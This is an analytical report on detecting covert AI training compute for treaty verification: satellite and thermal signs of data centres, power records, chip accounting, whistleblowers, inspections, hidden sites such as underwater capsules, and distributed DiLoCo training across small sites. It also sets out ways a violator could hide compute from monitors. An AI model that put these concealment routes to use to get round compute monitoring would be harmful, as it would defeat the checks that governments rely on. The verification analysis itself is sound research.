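Once analysts have found a site, its cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much computing it can hold. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. The power available to the computers is then

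**computer power = heat removed per unit × number of units / overhead**

where the overhead allows for the heat of lights and power supplies. About 80% of these estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true power. That depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first took air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

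### One building at four sizes

Computers equivalent to 100,000 H100s draw about 100 MW. In 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced a data centre of that power in Ajman, with 20 halls and a footprint of 100,000 square metres, or about 14 football pitches. FAS found the outline of the site in a free satellite image with ten-metre pixels, taken the day before the company announced that work had begun. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months to build, so observers have many chances to photograph the cleared land and the unfinished halls.

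Later pictures can sometimes show whether the machines are running. At CoreWeave's Virginia site, which has 88,000 H100-equivalents, the moving fans on one building's cooling towers left coloured smears in the image, so Epoch AI concluded that the building was in operation.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 10 MW and fits in about 2,000 square metres, less than a typical warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to have either cooling towers, which shed heat by evaporating water, or a large plant of water-cooled chillers, which work like household refrigerators. Such equipment pays for itself only at sites above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

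Koopmanschap and Barten therefore regard a set of cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building as an anomaly. But the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, and 3% of them is still well over 100,000, so the presence of towers doesn't narrow the search much. Their size is a better clue, because a 10 MW site needs tall arrays on the ground, while an ordinary commercial building may have a small unit on its roof.

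At 1,000 H100-equivalents and 1 MW, manufacturers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes that sit on the roof or on a concrete pad, and hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices have them too. Only 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers, but those buildings contain 19% of the floor space, so chillers are common on larger premises.

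A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container. Two to six ordinary air-conditioning units can cool it, and 43% of American commercial buildings have units of this general type. Koopmanschap and Barten find no distinctive external sign at this size.

How the building looks depends on how much heat it produces, so a given number of H100-equivalents becomes harder to spot as chips become more efficient. With the chips Google is likely to install in its newest Nebraska building, 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 2 MW. The site would probably have air-cooled chillers and look much like a hotel or a hospital from above.

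### The test behind the 10 MW figure

The main evidence that satellites can find sites down to 10 MW comes from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which classifies facilities in satellite images as data centres or something else. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the four was a small university cluster.

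Four sites is a small sample, and a program that could recognise half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could lie anywhere in that range. If it were just above 3.2 MW, the largest training run that could escape notice would be about a third of the size calculated earlier.

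The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large sites the program examined. If there were ten, a program that recognises only three in four data centres would still get a perfect score about 6% of the time. Establishing a detection rate of at least 90% with the usual 95% confidence would require 29 sites without a miss.

They also don't report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. Without that number, nobody can tell how well it would work in a nationwide search, since a program can have a high detection rate just by flagging many buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis. They add that a greater effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that published research doesn't reflect.

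### Heat in infrared images

Infrared cameras record how warm surfaces are, which can give evidence of whether a data centre is running. An ordinary photograph of a finished building seldom does. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, because the chips and their cooling never stop. Analysts need several images of the same building at different hours to check this. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, describes a nuclear precedent in which analysts used thermal satellite images to conclude that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating.

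In December 2025, the London company SatVu released a thermal image of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres (SatVu, 2025). *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the image shows heat in the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. The site is a bitcoin mine, where computers earn cryptocurrency by doing calculations, but an AI data centre using the same power would give off the same amount of heat.

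Small sites are also hard to resolve. With 3.5-metre pixels, the roof of a 2,000-square-metre building covers about 160 pixels, enough to see which parts are warm. A 12-metre container covers only two or three, compared with more than 100 in a photograph with 50-centimetre pixels.

Commercial thermal coverage of this quality has also been patchy. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that SatVu's first satellite took the Rockdale picture before its camera failed. SatVu had no satellite in orbit when it released the image. A foreign government needs no permission to take thermal images from space, just as it needs none for photographs.

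### Steady electricity demand

Electricity companies know how much power each customer draws and when, which no satellite can measure. Most commercial buildings use much more power during the day than at night. AI chips usually run around the clock, so a data centre's demand is high and nearly flat.

Many other customers also have flat demand. At 10 MW they include metal smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals. Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match because they too are buildings full of computers running day and night. The US Energy Information Administration, a government statistics agency, has identified 137 mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The largest reach 500 MW.

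At 1 MW, a data centre draws about as much electricity as a hotel, supermarket, cold-storage warehouse or telephone exchange. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that at 100 kW a secret site would be one of millions of similar customers in the United States alone. A meter reading could support a suspicion about a particular small building, but sorting customers by demand would produce an unmanageably long list.

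Getting the records is the greater obstacle for a foreign observer. They belong to the utility, and a government that is breaking an agreement is unlikely to hand them over. In some cases, the utility has no useful record because the owner generates power on site. Koopmanschap and Barten note that American policy may make on-site generation more common, in which case a missing record would be no reason for suspicion.

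A large private power plant is easy to photograph. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis. FAS reports that photographs taken from a chartered plane in the spring of 2025 showed 35, and argues that analysts could also have counted the turbines in satellite images. Turbines are distinctive at that scale because they have round exhaust stacks and stand in neat rows. But a 100 kW site could run on a single generator of the kind many buildings keep for emergencies.

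### Sound, vibration and electromagnetic emissions

Cooling fans and compressors hum and send vibrations through the ground. These vibrations are faint and continuous, unlike those from a nuclear explosion. Computing equipment also emits electromagnetic radiation. Sensors can measure all of these signs, but only from near the building.

For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten see such sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion about a known address rather than to search for new ones. An observer would need the host country's consent to place them, or would have to place them secretly. Supermarkets and cold stores also have compressors and fans, so the noise of these machines is evidence of cooling but not of computers. Electromagnetic emissions would be better evidence of electronics, though not necessarily of AI chips.

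The methods are most useful for underground facilities, which photographs can't show. According to Scher and Thiergart, governments already use geophysical methods to detect underground construction. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate the size at which vibrations or emissions become too weak to measure, but they point out that an owner could dampen the vibrations, in which case the site would count as hidden.

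### How many buildings look alike

A search is harder when more unrelated buildings share the signs. In *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated that the world had about 140 data centres above 100 MW and about 400 between 10 and 100 MW. They gave a 70% chance that the number above 0.1 MW was between 10,000 and 30,000. Koopmanschap and Barten add Pilz and Heim's ranges for the two larger sizes to get 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW.

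Pilz and Heim expected to have missed many sites, especially in China and among the smaller data centres that companies run for themselves. The industry has also grown since 2023:

- Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 publicly announced campus projects above 100 MW since early 2021. Some of these may never open.
- TechInsights' *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136; Average Size Increases* gives a count by the research firm Synergy of "hyperscale" data centres, a loose term for the large sites of big cloud companies. Synergy expects another 130 to 140 a year.
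- In June 2026, Bordelon, of Princeton University's library, described a commercial database with more than 13,000 data centres of all kinds, including cryptocurrency mines.

The older range of 335 to 1,325 is probably too low by now. If most hyperscale sites exceed 10 MW, as Pilz and Heim's use of the term suggests, the number of hyperscale sites alone would pass 1,325 within a year and a half of Synergy's count.

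The table applies these numbers to a search. As in the earlier example, there is one secret site, and the method flags 90% of secret sites and 1% of innocent look-alikes. The first row includes the 137 American cryptocurrency mines, and the second row's count is interpolated from the counts for larger and smaller data centres.

| Size of the secret site | Innocent look-alikes | False alarms | Chance that a flagged site is the secret one |
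|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 470 to 1,460 data centres and mines | 5 to 15 | 6% to 16% |
| 1 MW | About 3,000 data centres | 30 | 3% |
| 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres | 100 to 300 | 0.3% to 0.9% |
| 0.1 MW | 1 million buildings with similar demand | 10,000 | 0.01% |

The 1% rate is optimistic. The task in the first three rows is to separate AI data centres from other data centres, and a method that achieves 1% when separating data centres from hospitals may do much worse at this. At a rate of 5%, a worldwide search would produce 24 to 73 false alarms for a 10 MW site and 500 to 1,500 for a 0.1 MW one.

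The search is easier for a government that suspects one particular country. If that country has a tenth of the world's data centres, it has roughly 34 to 133 above 10 MW by the 2023 estimate, and analysts could study each one in detail without an automatic method. Above 0.1 MW it would have 1,000 to 3,000, in addition to all the ordinary buildings with similar air conditioning.

Flagging only buildings that two kinds of evidence point to can shorten the list of suspects. If photographs and electricity records each wrongly flagged 1% of buildings, and their errors were unrelated, both would wrongly flag only one building in 10,000. Among a million buildings, false alarms would drop from 10,000 to 100. But if each method alone had a 90% chance of flagging the secret site, the chance that both would flag it would be 81%.

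Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two sources as independent, but they are only partly independent. A cryptocurrency mine has both heavy cooling and flat demand, so it would probably turn up in both searches. Combining the methods helps most in ruling out buildings that resemble a data centre in only one respect, such as a hotel with large chillers but much lower demand at night.

Inspectors have to go inside the remaining candidate sites to clear them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) argues that satellite and aerial images are especially useful in combination with inspections of suspect sites. Inspectors could check 15 sites fairly quickly, but checking 10,000 would not be feasible.

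### What a real survey has found

Epoch AI's survey is the closest thing to a public test of these methods. Its analysts usually start by reading company announcements, news stories, social media posts and existing databases, and then look for the site in satellite images. When they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. The buildings they found there matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. They have also found new sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft data centres near a Meta site in Ohio.

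Local permits supply many of the details. In the United States, diesel generators and gas turbines normally require an air quality permit, and the application often gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources, got estimates between 139 and 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Other countries publish fewer documents, and an undeclared data centre might not have any.

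Searching without such leads is much harder. FAS judges that satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch and much better for following construction at a known location. One reason is that commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so photographing all of a country the size of France once would cost at least $8 million, and well over $100 million at the upper end. A government with its own satellites would avoid those prices, but its analysts or software would still have to examine all the images.

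As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its survey covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The figure was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Coverage has roughly tripled in about a year, though the wide interval makes the exact ratio uncertain.

The missing half may be absent because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites, covers the United States more thoroughly than other countries, and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, rather than because those sites are hidden. But Epoch AI's success is little evidence of whether outsiders can detect sites near 10 MW, because most of its sites are much larger. It gives a combined computer power of 15.1 gigawatts for 96 of them, an average of 157 MW each. Even one of the smaller sites, listed as *CoreWeave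 Marble NC*, is well above the threshold, with 43,000 H100-equivalents on 36 MW.

Epoch AI warns that some data centres are so obscure that no news story, rumour or database mentions them. Large ones are more likely to attract attention, but many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing. Satellites are supposed to work well at some of these sizes. A 50 MW site has unmistakable cooling equipment, but someone still has to look in the right place. So although an analyst can recognise a data centre in a picture once it reaches 10 MW, it may have to be considerably larger before a search of a whole country would find it.

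### Whether the chips are training anything

Even a perfect photograph of a building can't show the chips inside, and Pilz and Heim point out that AI computers sit in much the same servers and buildings as other computers. Scher and Thiergart also think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

Epoch AI infers a site's chips from its owner's purchases, which won't work for an undeclared site whose owner is unknown. An analyst might then know the site's power to within a factor of 1.4 but not whether it holds AI chips or how fast they are.

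It is even harder to establish how the chips are used. Pilz and Heim found in 2023 that few data centres existed solely for AI training and companies typically used the same machines to train models and to run them for customers. Even at well-documented American sites, Epoch AI often can't tell which AI company is renting the computers, because the contracts are secret.

During training, chips constantly exchange the updates that each has calculated, creating a pattern of network traffic that other work doesn't share. This pattern could in principle reveal a training run, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that in a single data centre the traffic stays on the internal network. Only occasional transfers, such as downloads of training data or software, need to cross the external connection, and those look much like anyone else's.

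## Hidden facilities, chip accounting and human sources

An owner hiding a data centre can change how it looks, where it stands and who knows about it, but 10,000 H100s will still give off about 10 MW of heat. The owner can only move that heat, spread it out or mix it with heat from something else.

A developer could hide chips by putting them on the same meter as a larger electricity customer. Parshall assumes that the chips would stand out if they used more than about a fifth of that customer's power. On that assumption, about 235,000 sites in the United States could hide 16 H100s, but fewer than 1,000 could hide 2,048, and only about fifty could hide 20,000. Those fifty are refineries, steel mills and similar plants in heavily documented industries. About half generate their own electricity, but they have to report how much, and their output appears in production and emissions statistics.

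Utilities have found much smaller hidden loads. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that they had about 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kW, roughly as much as a site with 16 H100s. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power flowing into its local lines with the power recorded by customers' meters, and used the differences to estimate where power was being stolen. It cut the theft by more than 80%. But the growers were hiding from the utility, and a government with a secret data centre could order the utility to cooperate.

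### Could a very large site stay hidden?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They rate satellites, aircraft and power records as partly effective against a disguised site of 100,000, but ineffective against one of 10,000. A 100-day run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If they are right, concealment could increase the size of the largest undetected run up to tenfold.

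Other sources are more confident that large sites can be detected. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists detectability among the main reasons to verify AI through its computing power. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call 100,000 H100s in one place "likely detectable". Parshall says a single large data centre is easy to identify by satellite.

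None of these statements comes from a study of disguised buildings. The UN board says, correctly, that chips and data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, but that doesn't show how well a disguise would work. Scher and Thiergart give no calculation. Parshall cites Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW figure, which assumes no concealment.

Koopmanschap and Barten also offer a judgement rather than a measurement. They acknowledge that active concealment needs much more research, and they think a hidden site of 100,000 would be difficult to achieve. The two positions are also compatible. If a disguised site of that size had an 80% chance of discovery, it would be "likely detectable" but still have a 20% chance of escaping detection.

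### Underwater data centres as a test case

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examine underwater data centres in detail as a way of hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents. These are sealed capsules that lose their heat to the sea and receive power and data through a cable from the shore. Microsoft ran one off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, with 864 servers and a power draw of 240 kW. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial ones, and its partly submerged site near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

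The hypothetical undersea training site would draw 150 to 200 MW and need 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each. No independently verified capsule has handled that much power. Supplying the site with power is not a serious obstacle, because submarine cables already carry gigawatts. Cooling is easier than on land.

Repairs are the main difficulty. Fewer than 1% of Microsoft's servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably in part because dry nitrogen in the capsule prevented corrosion. Nobody could repair those that did fail, so Microsoft moved their work to other servers. But the chips in a training run communicate constantly, so a single fault can interrupt the whole run. At the failure rate that Meta reported for Llama 3.1, a run on 100,000 H100s would be interrupted about every half hour. Many faults occur in the optical links between machines, which nitrogen does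 not protect and which technicians often fix by unplugging and cleaning them. A state could install many spare links and accept long delays. Teague and colleagues therefore consider such a site feasible, but only for a wealthy state that cares more about secrecy than about cost or speed.

Would its heat give it away? The rise in water temperature is roughly

**temperature rise = heat output / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)**

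where the heat capacity is about 4 million joules per cubic metre per degree. Suppose that a current of 0.17 metres per second carries away 200 MW from a site 100 metres wide, and that the heat mixes through 10 metres of water. The water warms by 0.3 °C, which is within the natural variation of the sea surface. Coastal currents are usually faster, so a satellite would probably detect nothing. In still water, a 150 MW site could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which would be much easier to notice. Researchers have used satellites to follow warm water for up to 100 km from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases its heat at the surface.

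Sound is slightly more promising. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 cycles per second, and Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could pick up the site from 5 to 20 km away. That is within a country's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast, so a foreign observer would need permission or a covert operation. The hum is also weak evidence, because ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same tone. To identify the capsules, an observer would probably have to send a vehicle with sonar, which an alert navy could detect.

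Satellites cannot detect a capsule under 30 metres of seawater with cameras or radar, but they can detect the work of installing it. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure hulls. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay the heavy power cables. Commercial ships normally broadcast their positions, and analysts can use radar images to find those that stop broadcasting. Repairs would also bring ships back to the site. However, analysts would miss the construction if the state laid its cable before monitoring began or passed the work off as an ordinary project.

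Teague and colleagues conclude that observers would be much more likely to find an underwater site during construction or maintenance than from its heat or sound. They consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings easier for a violator, because equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments and technicians can reach the machines. These sites may be easier to detect than underwater ones once they are running, but they attract less attention during construction. Neither this study nor Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates the chance of finding an underground or disguised site, so the most plausible kinds of hidden site have no tested detection threshold.

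### Counting chips instead of buildings

Even a perfectly disguised data center needs AI chips, and very few companies can make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that TSMC of Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced ones. Only three companies make the high-speed memory these chips use. If monitors know how many chips the factories have produced and who owns most of them, a hidden site could contain at most the chips that remain unaccounted for.

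Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to an owning company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they use as their upper bound.

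The bound is very loose, since a million H100s would deliver 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, seven times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. But it does rule out the very largest secret sites. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the largest training run in 2027 could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A secret project of that size would need more chips than are unaccounted for, however well it disguised the building.

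Outsiders can also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's survey of data centres covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. A company could buy chips openly and keep some at an undeclared address.

The accounts would have to be extremely accurate to reveal a site near the 10 MW threshold, because its 10,000 chips would be only 0.05% of 20.2 million. If, for illustration, theft, breakage and clerical errors left 0.1% of the records wrong, about 20,000 chips would be missing for innocent reasons, twice as many as the secret site contained. A site with 100,000 chips would be easier to notice, since it would leave a gap five times as large as the errors.

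Spot checks could help find hidden chips. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that inspectors verify the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. If a state moved 10,000 of the 20.2 million chips to a secret site but still listed them at their old addresses, about 4,650 random checks would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If it moved 100,000, about 465 checks would give the same chance. However, spot checks can't find chips that were never registered, and registering those that companies sold before any agreement would be a large task.

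Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, and they give three reasons:

- A state that already had the chips could probably hide groups of 5,000, each drawing only about 6 MW. It might even power them without the public grid. The United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more.
- Chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. In a 2024 estimate that they cite, more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen since, but a search for data centres would still lead inspectors to many irrelevant buildings, including secret government ones.
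- Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, so monitors could watch production much more easily than they could watch thousands of buildings.

They would still monitor the construction of data centres as a second source of evidence.

Tracking works better for future chips than for existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went to a monitored site, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Chips that this search missed could remain in use for years. According to the UN board, smugglers could also divert chips on their way to a monitored site, and developers could rent computers in another country.

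### Money, witnesses and intercepted messages

Chip purchases also leave financial records. At $30,000 each, the price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100, 10,000 chips cost $300 million and 100,000 cost $3 billion. The buyer also needs cooling, power and network equipment, and the suppliers keep records of these orders. Auditors could check an organisation's payments for inconsistencies. Baker and colleagues note that the organisation could forge its documents, though forgery is riskier when employees have a safe way to report it. A company would struggle to hide purchases of this size from its auditors, but a large state could probably pay for them from a secret budget.

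A secret project also needs people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers listed for three well-known models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centres. Parshall estimates that technicians make about one visit a year for every 16 chips, or about 625 visits a year for 10,000 chips. Concealment can add witnesses, since work such as excavation brings in people whom an ordinary data centre would not need.

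*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewarding whistleblowers and offering asylum to them and their families. As a precedent, Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The comparison may be too optimistic, because someone who reports a company's fraud in a country with independent courts takes a much smaller risk than someone who exposes a state secret under an authoritarian government.

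Interviews can uncover a violation even when nobody intends to reveal it, because people who are lying may contradict one another. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Lie detectors would add little certainty because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening, although the CIA requires polygraph tests for all its personnel.

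Intelligence agencies could also track the people with the necessary skills. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of their number, which is few enough for agencies to watch for unusual hiring or experts leaving their known employers. Undercover agents could pose as recruiters for a secret project, or as its representatives looking for chips to rent. Agencies might also intercept messages between the project's members or break into its computers. Arms control has a long history of this kind of monitoring. Nuclear treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to use its own technical means of surveillance and forbade the other to interfere with them. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national governments rather than through its own work.

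It is unclear how much these methods would find. Baker and colleagues say that the results of whistleblower programmes depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain, and that a violator could limit the project to a small, carefully vetted group. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect unilateral methods to show in broad terms what another state is investing in computing and power, but not to show reliably what the computers are doing. Scher adds that AI research seems harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres have a notable physical presence.

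### Inspections of suspect sites

A tip-off or a strange satellite image usually leaves doubt that only a visit can settle. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. If a state did refuse, an agreement could treat the refusal as a sign of guilt.

Baker and colleagues treat inspections of suspect sites as a supplement to other methods because inspectors must first know where to go. They expect underwater data centres and other hidden sites with strong security to be hard to detect using satellite images and public information. They consider whistleblowers and chip records more reliable against a violator who uses several small sites, because neither requires anyone to recognise a building from outside.

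Inspectors with enough access could instead choose sites at random. Parshall considers a single group of 2,048 H100s behind the meter of a larger American business. The group could complete about 10²⁶ FLOP in two years using 8-bit numbers. If inspectors visited 329 randomly chosen possible hosts a year, they would have a 95% chance of finding it within those two years. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency does about 30,000 inspections a year.

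The number is small because few businesses use enough power to hide such a load. The calculation assumes that electricity records are trustworthy and that inspectors never overlook the chips when they visit, so it suits a government policing companies on its own territory.

### How the risk of discovery builds up

If a secret project faces the same independent chance of discovery, p, every month, its total risk after t months is

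**P = 1 − (1 − p)^t**

If a project has a 3% chance of being discovered each month, the chance of discovery is 31% after one year and 52% after two. The 3% is illustrative, because nobody has measured the true rate. A project with 300 members would face about that risk if each member had a one in 10,000 chance of exposing it in any month. Baker and colleagues warn that AI systems may take over much of AI development. If automation cut the project's staff to 30 and nothing else changed, the monthly chance would fall to 0.3% and the two-year chance to 7%.

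To meet the 90% threshold in the definition of the minimum detectable run, human sources would need about a 9% chance of discovering the project each month over two years, or 50% each month over 100 days. Human sources alone are therefore unlikely to stop a short run once it has started. But they could also expose the project during construction. At 3% a month, a project that took two years to build its data centre would have a 52% chance of discovery before it trained anything.

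Whether such odds would deter a violator depends on what it stands to gain. In Parshall's model, a rational state breaks the agreement only if

**P < gain / (gain + penalty)**

where P is the chance of being caught as the state itself sees it. If the gain and the penalty are equal, anything above 50% is enough to deter it. A state that values a forbidden model at nine times the penalty will go ahead unless it expects at least a 90% chance of discovery.

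Because the risk grows with time, a violator can't reduce it simply by building a smaller site, which needs longer to do the same computation. Let N be the number of chips and s the computation that each delivers in a month. A run of C FLOP then takes C/(N × s) months. Suppose that the monthly chance of discovery is k × N^a, where k is a constant and the exponent a describes how quickly the risk grows with size. While the risks are small, the total is roughly the monthly chance multiplied by the number of months:

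**k × N^a × C/(N × s) = (k × C/s) × N^(a − 1)**

If a is greater than 1, a larger site has a higher total risk, so a small, slow run is safer for the violator. If a is less than 1, a large, fast run is safer. If a equals 1, size makes no difference to the risk.

The table applies this to the 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the earlier examples. It assumes a 3% monthly chance of discovery for a site with 1,350 H100-equivalents and uses a version of the formula that also works for large risks. All the percentages are illustrative.

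| Exponent a | Monthly chance at 10,000 H100-equivalents | Total risk: 10,000 for 100 days | Total risk: 1,350 for 740 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 10% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 24% | 52% |
| 1 | 20% | 52% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 87% | 52% |

The exponent probably differs between sources of evidence. For satellite images of undisguised sites, it should be well above 1 between 1 and 10 MW, because in that range a data centre becomes distinguishable from a hotel. Far above 10 MW it should be close to zero, because analysts can already recognise the building and a larger one is only slightly easier to spot. For human sources it is probably below 1, since a project with ten times as many chips doesn't need ten times as many researchers.

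A site too small for images to reveal therefore escapes one large risk, but making it much smaller mainly gives witnesses and intelligence agencies more time to detect it. Monitors with no other leads would have reason to concentrate on sites just below the limit of what satellites can recognise. That limit is a few megawatts for undisguised buildings and higher for disguised ones, though nobody has established how much higher.

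## One training run spread over many small sites

An observer who can find every data centre above 10 MW has a threshold for buildings. It is also a threshold for training runs only if an operator can't make several smaller buildings work on the same model. Let n be the number of sites and C_site the computation that each could do alone in the time available. The useful size of a distributed training run is then

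**C = n × C_site × e**

where e is the share of the combined computation that actually improves the model. If e were 1, ten sites just below 10 MW could complete a run of nearly 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, ten times the limit for one site. With ordinary training methods and ordinary internet connections, e is close to zero. Newer methods have raised it considerably for small numbers of sites, but nobody has measured it for thousands.

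### Why chips normally sit together

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of data and calculate the gradient, a set of numbers that indicates how every parameter should change. Developers speed this up by giving each of several groups of chips its own copy of the model and a share of the batch. The groups must average their gradients before the next step so the copies stay identical. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so developers divide each copy among many chips, which constantly pass intermediate results to one another.

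All this takes very fast connections. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) write in *Agora* that links inside a server carry hundreds of gigabytes per second and links between servers carry tens. An internet connection of a few hundred megabits per second is roughly a thousand times slower than the links between servers.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over typical home internet connections. At an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, the sites would need about eight days to exchange one set of gradients. Training took about 235,000 such exchanges, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

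### Training apart and averaging

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a method from 2023 that lets sites communicate much less often. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved, and the sites average these changes.
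4. The average change, usually combined with some momentum from earlier rounds, produces a new shared model, and the next round begins.

If H is 30, the sites communicate a thirtieth as often as in ordinary training. The original experiments raised H as high as 500 with only a small loss of quality.

Sites can also send less in each round. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model in which each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each change took 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position. This shrank each site's update from 288 gigabytes to about 2, a factor of 146. Each site kept a record of what it had left out and added it to the next round's changes, so the information was delayed rather than lost.

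### Why more sites mean more waste

While the sites work separately, their copies of the model drift apart because each learns from different data. Averaging the copies can then produce a model worse than any of them. With more sites, each copy also sees a smaller share of the data between rounds, so its changes are a less reliable estimate of how the shared model should be updated.

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured the effect at Google. They trained models of different sizes with 30 steps per round and compared the models' prediction errors on unseen text with those of ordinarily trained models. The table gives the change in error for three of the sizes.

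| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and shrinks as the model gets larger. With two copies, the largest model in the table did slightly better than its ordinary counterpart.

Prediction error falls so slowly with added computation that offsetting even a 1% increase takes much more computation. Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, a run over 10,000 sites would need six times the computation of a centralised one. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and it goes more than a thousand times beyond the largest number of copies that Charles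 and colleagues tested.

Longer gaps between rounds also hurt performance. In experiments for *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), raising H from 100 to 1,000 barely affected a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. Larger models therefore seem to handle many copies better than smaller models do, but long gaps worse. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats the drop in performance with more sites and longer rounds as an unsolved problem, and looks for better ways to combine the copies.

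*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 9 billion parameters with eight separate groups of chips. It found no meaningful difference between these models and ordinarily trained ones on standard tests of text and image understanding. These tests are noisy, however, and could easily miss a 1% difference in prediction error.

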